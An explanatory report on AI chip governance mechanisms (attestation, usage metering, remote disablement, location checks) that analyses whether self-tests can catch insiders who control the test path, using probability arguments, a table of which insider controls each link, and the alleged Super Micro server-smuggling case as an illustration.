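# Can governance mechanisms on AI chips detect tampering by insiders who control the tests?

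## What chip governance mechanisms report and what a self-test can show

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by NVIDIA, and a frontier developer may use more than a hundred thousand of them. The chips are physical, expensive and made by very few firms, so people who want to govern AI often focus on them. A chip governance mechanism is a function of the chip, or of the equipment and low-level software (firmware) around it, that lets an outsider learn something about the chip or limit what it does. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that some of these functions may require changes only to firmware or drivers, not to the chip itself.

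The operator is the party that holds and runs the chips, such as a cloud company or an AI laboratory. The verifier is the party that reads a chip's report and decides whether to believe it. An insider is any person or organisation with authorised access to the chip, its keys, its surroundings or its inspection, and the operator usually has more of that access than anyone else. Ordinary computer security protects a machine's owner from strangers, whereas chip governance examines the owner, and the examination takes place in the owner's building and over the owner's network.

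### Four functions

Attestation is a signed report of a chip's identity and the software it has loaded. The chip computes a digest of its firmware, a short number that changes if any part of the firmware changes, and signs it with its attestation key, a secret that is supposed to stay on the chip. NVIDIA advertises the result as "independent confirmation that systems are authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". That assurance depends on the root of trust, the part of the chip that the other security functions assume is correct. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a working example in which Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centres. Google both operates and verifies those chips, so it has no reason to falsify the result. In chip governance, the operator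 and the verifier are separate parties who may not trust each other.

Usage metering means counting the computation a chip performs. Regulators want this number because laws refer to it. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ansari's survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report themselves. Engineers have proposed three ways to get the number from the chip instead. One design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. At fewer than 40,000 transistors a block, ten thousand blocks would take up only about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on an NVIDIA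 H100. Another design places a separate processor in a sealed enclosure and routes all of the AI chip's inputs and outputs through it. The cheapest option is to reuse the performance counters that the H100 already has. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a hostile operator, since the counters were made for debugging and firmware can access them.

Remote disablement is stopping or slowing a chip from afar. A controller can do this by sending a command or by withholding an operating licence, which is a signed permission that expires after a set time or amount of use. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a version in which the chip uses up its licence as it computes, and throttles or turns off when the licence runs out. Unlike a command, an expired licence stops the chip even if no signal reaches it. But a use-limited licence can be no more trustworthy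 than the meter that measures use, because the licence lasts too long if the meter undercounts.

A location check estimates where a chip is, or at least rules out places where it cannot be. In the favoured method, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed answer, and the server times the round trip. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer that arrives after 10 milliseconds came from no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Officials "can rule out that the chip is further away", as the researcher Erich Grunewald puts it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Slow networks can make a nearby chip look distant, which will frustrate honest operators, but no operator can make a signal travel faster than light. The time limits the distance to whatever holds the attestation key, so it limits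 the distance to the chip only as long as the key is in the chip and nowhere else.

### Who would rely on the reports, and what exists

Export-control agencies have the most immediate use for chip governance mechanisms. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the rules, has had no reliable way to know who holds a chip after it leaves the country. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, conceded to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting NVIDIA-powered machines into China.

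Domestic regulators are in an easier position because they can compel cloud companies to hand over billing records and identify their customers. Ansari concludes that these administrative tools work well enough for now. Two rival states that reached an agreement would rely more on location checks, attestation and perhaps remote disablement. The parties to a treaty with many members would want metering and off-switches built into the hardware. The survey's main finding here is that the functions a treaty needs most are the furthest from ready.

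| Function | In use, or shown to work | Only designed | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Commercial services for recent data-centre GPUs | Versions that hold against a state with physical access | Near-term; needs research for hostile settings |
| Location checks | NVIDIA's software service; a demonstration on H100 chips | Versions in strongly tamper-resistant hardware | Near-term; needs research for the hardware version |
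| Usage metering | Performance counters made for debugging | Security blocks; enclosed processors | Needs research |
| Remote disablement | Licences that unlock features on some commercial chips | Off-switches and licences for a whole AI chip | Needs research; politically speculative |

The mechanisms in the top half of the table have advanced quickly. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing ("neoclouds") to use Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The requirement makes an industry objection from earlier in the year much weaker, because a company does not usually make its customers use something it believes cannot work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to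 which NVIDIA belongs, had called the tracking mandates in the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, has since said that NVIDIA's staff privately took the opposite view. NVIDIA's announcement does not address whether the service works against a customer who wants it to fail.

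Attestation can also now cover several GPUs at once. Intel's documentation for its own attestation service lists multi-GPU attestation on both the H100 and the newer B200, whereas Ansari's survey repeats an earlier finding that protected computing could not span multiple GPUs. Multi-GPU attestation still falls far short of verifying a training run across a whole data centre.

Metering and disablement, in the bottom half of the table, have made little progress. In January 2024 CNAS estimated that leading firms could build adequately secure hardware in 18 months to four years. More than two years later Ansari reported that nobody had fabricated the security blocks or the enclosed processor, or tested them against physical attack, and allowed a further four years after development for the chips to spread. Congress is not pushing for an off-switch either. The Chip Security Act's text says it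 does not require a "kill switch", and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, also emphasises this. A verifier today can therefore judge designs for metering and disablement but has no track record to assess.

### The path of one result

Everything a test result passes through, from the thing measured to the person who reads the result, makes up the test path. Fleet Intelligence offers a real one to follow, because NVIDIA has described how its integrity check runs, daily or on demand:

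1. The thing measured is the GPU's firmware and configuration.
2. A software agent on the operator's machine asks for measurements, and the GPU produces them while it is running.
3. The GPU signs the measurements with a key whose certificate traces back to NVIDIA's root of trust.
4. The signed measurements form the report, which NVIDIA calls evidence.
5. The agent sends the evidence over a secure channel to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
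6. That service compares the evidence with a manifest of expected values, which NVIDIA generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence.

The operator then sees the result on a dashboard and can download it as part of a report. If an official accepts that download instead of asking NVIDIA for the result directly, this adds a seventh step to the path, one that the operator controls.

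Once the GPU signs the report in step 3, neither the agent nor the network can change a measurement without invalidating the signature. The verifier therefore depends on them to deliver the report but doesn't need to trust them for its content. If the measuring circuit reads the wrong thing or the key signs a false value, the later steps can't correct the error and will deliver it with a valid signature.

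The same agent also collects temperature, power draw, utilisation and error counts. NVIDIA describes a signature on the integrity evidence but doesn't mention one on these readings, so they don't merit the same trust, even though they appear on the same dashboard.

Fleet Intelligence monitors NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it offers cryptographic attestation only on the last two, not on Hopper chips such as the H100. According to TechInformed's account of a Reuters report, the location feature runs in a software agent that the customer installs, and estimates a chip's position from how long messages take to reach NVIDIA's servers.

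### What self-tests were for

In a self-test, a device checks itself and reports the result. Engineers did not invent self-tests to catch cheating, as shown by FIPS 140-3, the standard that made them routine in security hardware. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued it in 2019 to set requirements for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs messages and protects keys. At start-up, a module must check the integrity of its own software or firmware. Before it first uses an algorithm, it must also test it, typically with a known-answer test, in which the module runs the algorithm on an input the designers stored and compares the result with the correct output they stored with it. If the two differ, the module enters an error state and stops its cryptographic work.

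Broken encryption is hard to notice. A faulty circuit may produce data that looks as random as properly encrypted data, and its users will find out much too late. The known-answer test is very good at catching such faults. A worn transistor or a flipped bit in memory has no tendency to produce the right answer, and if a fault made a 128-bit output random, the output would match the stored answer about once in 2^128 tries. The test can still miss a fault in circuitry that the stored input never exercises, but engineers know how to improve coverage.

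That reasoning assumes that faults arise independently of the test, but someone who alters a chip on purpose can design the alteration to pass it. In a known-answer test, the device holds the input and the expected output, makes the comparison itself, and reports only "pass". That report is informative if the part that sends it is sound, but if the alteration reached that part, the verifier learns only that the device can still send "pass". Repeating the test every hour or adding more known answers does not help, because every test has the same weakness.

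Start-up integrity tests can protect better against deliberate alteration. If the test checks a digital signature on the firmware, a person without the maker's signing key cannot write new firmware that passes, however well that person knows the test. NVIDIA's attestation builds on the same idea. But the protection holds only if the operator cannot alter the code that checks the signature, and no self-test can establish that. Certification does not establish it either, because an accredited laboratory examines a module's design and some specimens before the product goes on sale, whereas a verifier wants to know about a particular chip that the operator has held for two years.

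### Tamper protection

Engineers therefore try to prevent physical access to the critical parts. People often call such parts "tamper-proof", but the term is not very useful because it does not distinguish between properties that help a verifier in different ways.

A tamper-resistant device is hard to alter, for example because it has a tough coating or a layout that makes its circuits difficult to reach, but resistance alone doesn't alert the verifier if someone succeeds. A tamper-evident device shows marks, such as a broken seal, after someone alters it. The marks are useful only if an inspector examines the right device and knows what an intact one looks like. A tamper-responding device has sensors that detect an intrusion, and it erases its secrets at once. FIPS 140-3 uses all of these across its security levels. Level 2 requires evidence of tampering, Level 3 requires a response when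 someone opens a cover, and Level 4 requires an envelope that detects intrusion from any direction.

Remote attestation provides little evidence of physical alteration unless the chip has a tamper response, such as erasing its attestation key. A chip without its key can no longer sign reports, so an intrusion at the operator's site causes a test failure that the remote verifier can see. The enclosed-processor design for metering relies on this response, and some versions also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip.

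Commercial AI chips do not offer this protection at the level governance requires. CNAS warned in 2024 that makers do not typically design the commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and proposed tamper evidence as the next step wherever occasional inspections are possible. Ansari reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that operators differ widely in what they can do to a chip, but that even a state with a specialist laboratory would struggle to work on thousands of chips one by one, and a good regime would ensure that the attempt left traces. Nuclear safeguards take a comparable approach, in which inspectors aim to detect cheating and do not expect to make it impossible. This standard is sensible, but it shifts the burden from the chip to the inspectors, because tamper evidence helps only if someone examines it.

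### When a pass is evidence

How much a verifier learns when a chip passes a test depends on the test's sensitivity, the chance that it flags an altered chip. For illustration, suppose a verifier believes before any test that an operator has altered 5 percent of its chips. Suppose also that 99 percent of unaltered chips pass, and the rest fail through ordinary faults. If the test's sensitivity is 90 percent, only a tenth of altered chips pass, so a pass lowers the probability that a given chip is altered from 5 percent to about half a percent.

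If every altered chip returns the expected answer, the test's sensitivity is zero, and the probability of alteration after a pass is 5.05 percent. This is very slightly higher than before the test, because unaltered chips sometimes break and fail, while these altered chips never fail. A pass multiplies the odds that a chip is altered by the chance that an altered chip passes, divided by the chance that an unaltered chip passes. When that ratio is one, the verifier learns nothing about whether the chip is altered, however many passes it collects.

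Chipmakers routinely measure fault rates, so the chance that an unaltered chip passes a self-test is easy to estimate. The chance that an altered chip passes is much harder to estimate, because it depends on who altered the chip and what they had access to, and test records from unaltered chips contain no information about it.

Human inspections can also fail to distinguish a smuggler from an honest buyer. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data centre to satisfy inspectors, then shipped them to China. The inspectors saw real chips in the right place, just as they would have with an honest buyer, and their visit could not show whether the chips stayed there afterwards.

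A verifier who receives a pass therefore has to ask what outside the operator's control would have made the chip less likely to pass if the operator had altered it.

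## Find out who controls each part of the test

A verifier needs to work out which parts of the test the operator controls and which it doesn't. The operator is only one of several insiders who might want a false pass. Others design the chip, sign its firmware, build it into a server, sell the server, or show an inspector around the building.

The first task is therefore to draw up a table, with the links of the test path down the side and the possible insiders across the top. Six groups cover most cases:

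- The operator's staff run the machines and the network.
- The server maker installs the chips in servers and ships them.
- A broker arranges the sale and may handle the goods on their way to the buyer.
- The vendor's key custodians are the chip company's employees who guard the keys with which it signs firmware and certifies each chip's attestation key.
- The designer draws up the chip's circuits, and the foundry manufactures them.
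- The inspector's escort meets the inspector at the site, unlocks the doors and answers questions.

### A control table for remote attestation

The table below covers a remote attestation service like Fleet Intelligence. In this case, the operator chooses which machines to enrol, and an official reads the copy of the result that the operator downloads. The last row adds a site visit. "Yes" means the insider could falsify the link with ordinary access. "Attack" means the insider would first have to defeat a technical protection.

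| Link of the test path | Operator's staff | Server maker | Broker | Key custodians | Designer or foundry | Inspector's escort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of chips to test | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firmware in the chip | Attack | Attack | Attack | Yes | Yes | No |
| Circuit that measures the firmware | Attack | Attack | Attack | No | Yes | No |
| Attestation key and its certificate | Attack | Attack | Attack | Yes | Yes | No |
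| Delivery of the signed report | Can only block it | No | No | No | No | No |
| Expected values and verdict | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copy that the official reads | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| What an inspector sees on a visit | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Cryptography protects the middle of this path much better than the ends. The operator's staff would have to defeat a protection to falsify the firmware, the measuring circuit or the key, but they can simply leave a chip off the list or edit the official's copy of the verdict. An official can close both gaps without new hardware by comparing the operator's list with the chip vendor's production records and collecting the verdict directly from the attestation service.

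A person with a single "Yes" in the table may be able to falsify the result, unless a later step would expose the change. Some "Yes" entries are unavoidable, because somebody has to design the chip and write down the expected values. A verifier can realistically aim to ensure that the people with a "Yes" gain nothing from a false result and don't work with those who do. A US export official may be content to rely on NVIDIA, although NVIDIA earns its money from the customers it would be checking. A Chinese official verifying an American laboratory's compliance with a treaty would have much less reason to accept a verdict from an American chip company.

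Giving a whole company one column is also a mistake if its employees have different interests. A server maker's compliance officer wants to find diverted machines, but one of its sales executives may profit from diverting them.

### Resources and access

The verifier's concern about an "Attack" entry should depend on who would be attacking. Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers by their resources, and each tier requires a different kind of protection.

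Commercial actors want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence-checking software, and don't open the chip. Known techniques can deal with them in principle: a hardware root of trust, signed firmware, and secure boot, in which a chip won't start software without a valid signature. The H100 already has some form of each. But its designers intended them to separate customers who share a cloud machine, not to withstand physical attack.

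Well-resourced groups outside government could also physically attack a limited number of chips in places where the authorities leave them alone. Protection against them has to make cheating more expensive than complying. Ansari doubts that the very small, scattered security blocks proposed for metering can do this, because experience with smart cards and payment terminals shows that such protection takes space, power and design effort. A sealed enclosure is less exposed, since its designer can concentrate the protection in one place.

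Ansari's standard for states with specialist laboratories is that an attack should leave traces, which examiners could find through inspections, cross-sections of sample chips, or inconsistencies in a registry that tracks every chip. The more serious danger from a state is an alteration made during design, packaging or manufacture, because a single alteration then affects a whole production run. Seals and tamper sensors do not help here because nobody tampers with the finished chip.

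The tiers help a verifier decide how strong a chip's protection should be, but they rank adversaries by their resources, while the control table ranks them by which parts of the test they can access. A broker with no technical skill may be able to decide which building an inspector visits, while a state with an excellent laboratory may never get access to the vendor's signing keys. A verifier who considers only the tiers will spend money on hardening the chip and may overlook the broker's influence over inspections.

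### When altered chips produce the same evidence

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a software version of the supply-chain problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns human-readable source code into machine instructions. Thompson showed that someone who alters a compiler can hide changes in the programs it produces, including later versions of the compiler, and leave no trace in the source code. Reviewers could read every line of that source and find nothing wrong, because the changes are only in the compiled program that the machine runs.

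The computer scientist David Wheeler later developed a remedy. An examiner rebuilds the suspect compiler from its source, using a second compiler from an unrelated supplier, and compares the result with the original bit by bit. An alteration shows up as a difference unless someone has altered the second compiler in the same way. Checking a chip is harder, because nobody can rebuild one from its design files overnight and compare the two copies bit by bit. An examiner has to cut up samples and look at them.

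Thompson's reviewers fail for a reason that applies to any test, and a little probability makes it exact. Let e stand for everything the verifier receives about a chip: signed reports, readings, photographs, an inspector's notes. Unaltered chips produce each possible e with probability U(e), and altered chips produce it with probability A(e). The verifier follows some rule for deciding which chips to flag, and r(e) is the chance that the rule flags a chip that produced e. Then:

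- false-alarm rate = the sum, over every possible e, of r(e) × U(e)
- sensitivity = the sum, over every possible e, of r(e) × A(e)

If the operator of an altered chip can produce the same evidence as an honest operator, A(e) equals U(e) for every e. The two sums are then identical under any rule, so the verifier catches altered chips at the same rate as it accuses honest operators.

Suppose a verifier oversees 10,000 chips, of which 500 are altered, and its rule flags 1 percent of unaltered chips. If the evidence is the same for both kinds, the rule flags 95 unaltered chips and 5 altered ones. Altered chips make up 5 percent of the flagged group, the same share as in the whole fleet, so the rule does no better than choosing 100 chips at random. A stricter rule that flags 20 percent of altered chips will also flag 20 percent of unaltered ones. More analysts or a better algorithm cannot help,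 because they change only the rule, r(e).

The same sums also limit what a test can achieve when altered and unaltered chips produce partly different evidence. Sensitivity can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance, which is the sum of A(e) − U(e) over all the evidence that altered chips produce more often. If 30 percent of altered chips produce evidence that no unaltered chip ever does, and the other 70 percent are indistinguishable from unaltered chips, the gap can't exceed 30 percentage points. A rule that flags all of that distinctive evidence and 1 percent of everything else would have a sensitivity of 30.7 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

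Even a small difference between an altered chip and an unaltered one can reveal tampering if the test is repeated enough times and the operator can't remove the difference. If an unaltered chip responds late 1 percent of the time and an altered one 3 percent, a thousand independent requests should produce about 10 late responses from the unaltered chip and 30 from the altered one. An unaltered chip would very rarely produce 30 by chance.

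The argument concerns what an operator could do, but real operators may be careless. A verifier who catches careless operators still doesn't know how many careful ones passed the same test, because it has no record of the altered chips it missed. A record of successful detections is therefore weak evidence that a test works.

### The attempt to do it in software

Some engineers hoped to avoid the problem without putting any protected secret in the device. In 2004 Arvind Seshadri, Adrian Perrig and colleagues proposed SWATT, a scheme for small embedded devices. The verifier sends the device a random number, which determines the order in which the device reads its own memory. As it reads, the device computes a checksum, a short number that depends on everything it reads. The verifier checks the checksum and times the response. A device with altered memory can still give the right answer, but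 hiding the alteration takes extra work, so the answer should be late.

This idea is clever because an altered device can produce the same answer, so the verifier also checks how long the answer took. But it works only if the verifier knows exactly what hardware is in the device and how fast it runs, nobody can write a faster version of the checksum program, and the device gets no help from another machine. In 2009 Claude Castelluccia and colleagues published attacks on software-only schemes, and Perrig and Leendert van Doorn, another of SWATT's designers, published a refutation. They disagreed largely about whether the attacks broke the idea itself or only particular versions and assumptions.

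For AI chips, the assumption that the device gets no outside help matters more than the dispute. A verifier can perhaps be confident that a simple sensor on a workbench is computing alone. But an AI chip sits among thousands of other fast processors on a network that the operator controls, and the verifier may be on another continent. Unless something ties the answer to one particular chip, the verifier doesn't know which processor it is timing.

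### Three ways out

An altered chip will produce different evidence from an unaltered one only if something prevents the insider from faking the unaltered chip's evidence. Any of three things can do this: a secret the insider cannot extract, a physical limit the insider cannot overcome, or an observation by someone else.

Attestation relies on **a secret the insider cannot extract**. The verifier sends a fresh random challenge each time, so old answers don't work, and only a holder of the attestation key can sign a new one. But a signature shows only that the key was used, so its value depends on how long the chip can protect the key from someone with physical access to the chip. The secret also gives no protection against people who legitimately have access to it. If a key custodian certifies a false key, the verifier will receive a valid signature that appears to come from a real chip when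 no such chip exists.

Location checks also rely on the speed of light, a physical limit the insider cannot beat. This limit holds equally against a small smuggler and a state laboratory, so the verifier doesn't have to guess the adversary's budget. But it rules out very few lies, because a timed reply limits how far away the chip can be without showing what the chip is computing or who is using it. The measurement also adds links to the test path. Someone has to run the server that sends the challenge, know the server's location and keep its clock accurate, and each of these tasks needs a row in the control table.

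**An outside observation** could be an electricity company's meter reading, a customs record or an inspector's own measurement. It doesn't require the chip to keep a secret, and it can still work if the chip was altered at the factory. It also makes imitation harder when the verifier combines it with other evidence, because the insider then has to make the chip's report and the outside observation agree. But people can deceive the observer or choose who the observer is. The observation is an independent check only if the operator controls nothing it depends on, including the choice of observer, the timing of the visit and the objects on display.

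A mechanism can combine secrets, physical limits and outside observations. A timed location check needs both a secret and a physical limit, because without the secret the verifier cannot tell which device replied. An inspector who visits a data centre and requests signed reports from the machines there combines a secret with an outside observation.

### The Super Micro case

A criminal case in New York shows what can happen when a check has none of the three. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around NVIDIA's chips: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor and broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to a Department of Justice press release titled *Three Charged with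 Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, called Company-1 in the indictment, to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, many of which then went to China without a licence.

Sun is the only one of the three who has admitted anything. Sun pleaded guilty in the federal court in Manhattan on Thursday 8 October 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods from the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* dates the plea agreement 12 November, but that cannot be the date of the plea, because news outlets were already reporting it on 10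 October.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty. He is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, and prosecutors consider him a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive has told investors that the company was a victim. In August the company announced that an investigation led by its board had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, according to Gerut (2026), a Fortune editor. Sun's plea establishes his guilt on the four counts, but it doesn't prove every detail in the indictment or anything against Liaw or Chang.

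The indictment describes three checks. Super Micro's compliance team began an audit in late 2024 and held a more rigorous one in August 2025. In December 2025, the US Commerce Department sent an officer to verify that the servers were where the buyer said they were. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China, and that the people under investigation showed the checkers non-working replicas. The table below lists what the checkers relied on. Everything in its right-hand column is an allegation, drawn from the Department of Justice's release, a summary of the indictment titled *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), and Gerut (2026), *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*.

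| What the checkers relied on | Who controlled it, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|
| Documents naming the end user | The defendants and the buyer's executives |
| The compliance team's holds on shipments | Liaw and Chang, who took steps to remove them |
| Leases showing that the buyer had room for the servers | Chang, who helped to produce false ones |
| The choice of auditor in 2024 | Chang, who arranged for a "friendly" one |
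| Access to the sites during audits | Chang and the buyer's executives |
| The servers on display in August 2025 | Sun and Chang, who staged replicas |
| Serial numbers before the December 2025 inspection | Sun and another broker, who moved the labels |
| Answers to the federal officer's questions | Sun, who claimed to work for the buyer's law firm |

If the allegations are true, people who stood to gain from a pass controlled every row of the table, and not all of them worked for the operator. Two held senior positions at the server maker, whose own compliance team was trying to find out where the machines had gone. A table drawn up in advance with a single column for "server maker" would therefore have been misleading. Sun would have needed two columns, because he was a broker and, in December, also acted much like the inspector's escort.

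The August audit produced a count of 2,107 servers, but a replica with the right label adds one to the total just as a real server does. EconoTimes attributes the figure to Super Micro's compliance team, while Gerut reports that Sun texted it to Liaw and said the audit had gone smoothly. Prosecutors also allege that a compliance worker was off site during the audit, being entertained at the buyer's expense. If so, it is unclear how much of the count anyone independent saw. Estimates of the number of replicas range from "hundreds" in Gerut's article to "thousands" in the Department of Justice's release.

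Ansari's standard for well-resourced groups is that cheating should cost more than complying. An inspection that someone can defeat with labour alone falls far short of that standard when the goods are worth as much as the servers in this case. According to Gerut, Sun estimated that the staging would need about 100 people, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus. Prosecutors value the servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone at more than $510 million, and a hundred temporary workers cost almost nothing by comparison.

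Reviewing paperwork did not reveal the scheme either. *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest* (Gerut, 2026) reports that a committee of Super Micro's board examined 11 export transactions in 2024 and saw no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around the rules. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023. The public accounts do not identify the 11 transactions, so possibly none involved Company-1. But even if a reviewer had examined Company-1's file, it would have contained documents naming Company-1 as the end user, just as an honest customer's file would.

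Much of the public evidence comes from outside the inspections. Prosecutors quote messages between the defendants and cite surveillance recordings of Sun and another broker preparing the replicas. The alleged conspirators did not intend outsiders to see either the messages or the preparations. It is also unclear whether the replicas passed the December inspection, because the Department of Justice describes them as an "attempt" to pass it and does not give the result.

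### What an attestation request would have added

The alleged scheme defeated an inspection and did not involve an on-chip mechanism. Nobody has alleged that the defendants altered a chip, extracted a key or falsified a signed report, and no public account mentions an auditor requesting one from a chip, so the case doesn't provide evidence that attestation fails. It is good evidence that people will put great effort into producing a false pass, and that they will concentrate on the parts of the test that take no technical skill to subvert.

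A working attestation request would have made these replicas much harder to pass off as servers. An inspector could have picked a unit, asked for it to be switched on, and sent a fresh challenge to the chips supposedly inside. A non-working replica contains no attestation key, so it can't sign an answer. Moving a serial-number label wouldn't help, because the chip's identity depends on its key. If every unit on display was a replica, a single request would have revealed a problem. If the replicas were mixed with real servers, the chance of finding one would have depended on how many units the inspector tried. The servers in the case held H100, H200 and B200 chips, and commercial services can already attest at least the H100 and the B200.

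The inspector would still have needed to control how the request reached the chip and how the verdict came back. A valid signature shows that a genuine chip produced it, but not that the chip is in the box in front of the inspector. To check that, the inspector would have to connect directly to the machine or time the reply. The inspector would also have to get the verdict from the attestation service, not from a screen that the escort holds up. And the request would have to name particular chips, so someone must have recorded which chips went into which server and who bought it. NVIDIA can supply the chips' identities, but the server maker knows which customer received them, so in this case that record would have passed through the company where two of the defendants worked.

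Attestation would also have let the verifier repeat the check after the inspector left. In the Malaysian case that CNAS recounts, a verifier sending regular requests might have noticed when the chips stopped responding or began responding from too far away.

The main practical difficulty is that the servers were supposedly in storage. A boxed server has no power or network connection, so even an honest buyer's machines would not have answered a remote request. A buyer with only replicas could have given the same explanation, and an official who accepted it could again only have counted boxes. The request would have been useful only if the official could insist that someone unpack a server and plug it in.

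## Check what an attestation report proves

Suppose the official does get a server unpacked and plugged in, and its chips return a valid attestation report. The official then knows that the server isn't an empty replica. What else the report proves depends on how the chip produced it, who supplied the values it had to match, and what nobody measured.

### Who plays which part

The usual vocabulary for attestation comes from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published it as "informational", though people often call it a standard. It defines roles and terms but doesn't specify a protocol.

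| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | For an NVIDIA data-centre GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | NVIDIA, which certifies the chip's key |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected values | NVIDIA |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected values | NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, or software the customer runs |
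| Relying party | Acts on the result | A cloud customer or an export official |

An official who uses NVIDIA's service leaves the comparison to NVIDIA and makes only the final decision. Doing the comparison in-house would still involve relying on NVIDIA, because even a locally run verifier gets its expected values and certificate status from the company, according to Intel's documentation for its own attestation service.

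Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for an attestation result to reach the party relying on it. In the "passport" model, the attester obtains the result and presents it to whoever asks. In the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it for checking. An official who collects the result directly from the attestation service is using a background check. A passport can still work if the official insists on the original. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the attestation service signs its results, so an operator couldn't edit one undetected, as it could a dashboard download, but it could still choose which result to show and when.

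### From the factory to the verdict

NVIDIA publishes only outlines of how attestation works on its chips. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the H100's attestation sequence by recording the data passing between NVIDIA's software and the chip and comparing it with the company's patents. They studied the chip in its confidential computing mode. This mode makes the GPU part of a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from whoever runs the machine.

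1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into tiny fuses on the chip. It also issues a certificate for that key.
2. At start-up, permanent read-only code runs first and begins secure boot, stage by stage. The chip records digests of what it has loaded.
3. The chip mixes its fused secret with firmware measurements to produce its attestation key, so different firmware should yield a different key. The identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key.
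4. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It substitutes its own copy of the root, because the driver on the operator's machine supplies three of the five and a compromised driver could supply a false one.
5. The verifier asks an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of these certificates.
6. The verifier requests a report and sends a fresh random challenge, called a nonce. The chip returns the nonce with 64 measurement records and its driver and firmware versions, and signs the whole with the attestation key.
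7. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's manifests for those versions, checks the signatures on them, and compares each record with the allowed values. A single mismatch means a fail.

*EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on confidential AI systems, says that if everything matches, the GPU "is assumed to be in an expected state". A pass shows only that, after the verifier chose its nonce, someone used an NVIDIA-certified key to sign a list of measurements that NVIDIA approves. To conclude that a particular chip is doing only permitted work, the verifier must also assume that the measurements cover everything relevant, that nothing has changed since the chip took them, that only the chip can use the key, and that no work takes place beyond what the report covers.

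The verdict also includes details beyond pass or fail. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate entries for the nonce, the signature, the status of each certificate chain and the reason for any revocation. Other entries show whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled. An official should write rules for these entries in advance. A laboratory may have a good reason to run a chip with debugging enabled, but an export agency probably shouldn't rely on that chip's report of its own state.

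### Parts of the system that nobody measured

The GPU's report covers only the GPU. It does not identify the program the operator is running, because that program starts on the server's main processor (CPU). When confidential computing is on, the CPU produces a second report, which measures a confidential virtual machine. This is a software-defined computer whose memory the CPU encrypts to keep out the host's administrators. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote party checks both reports together before trusting the system with data.

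Cloud customers benefit greatly from the pair. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, lists what a dishonest host could do without them: skip the encryption while claiming to use it, alter the customer's code before loading it, or run a different program.

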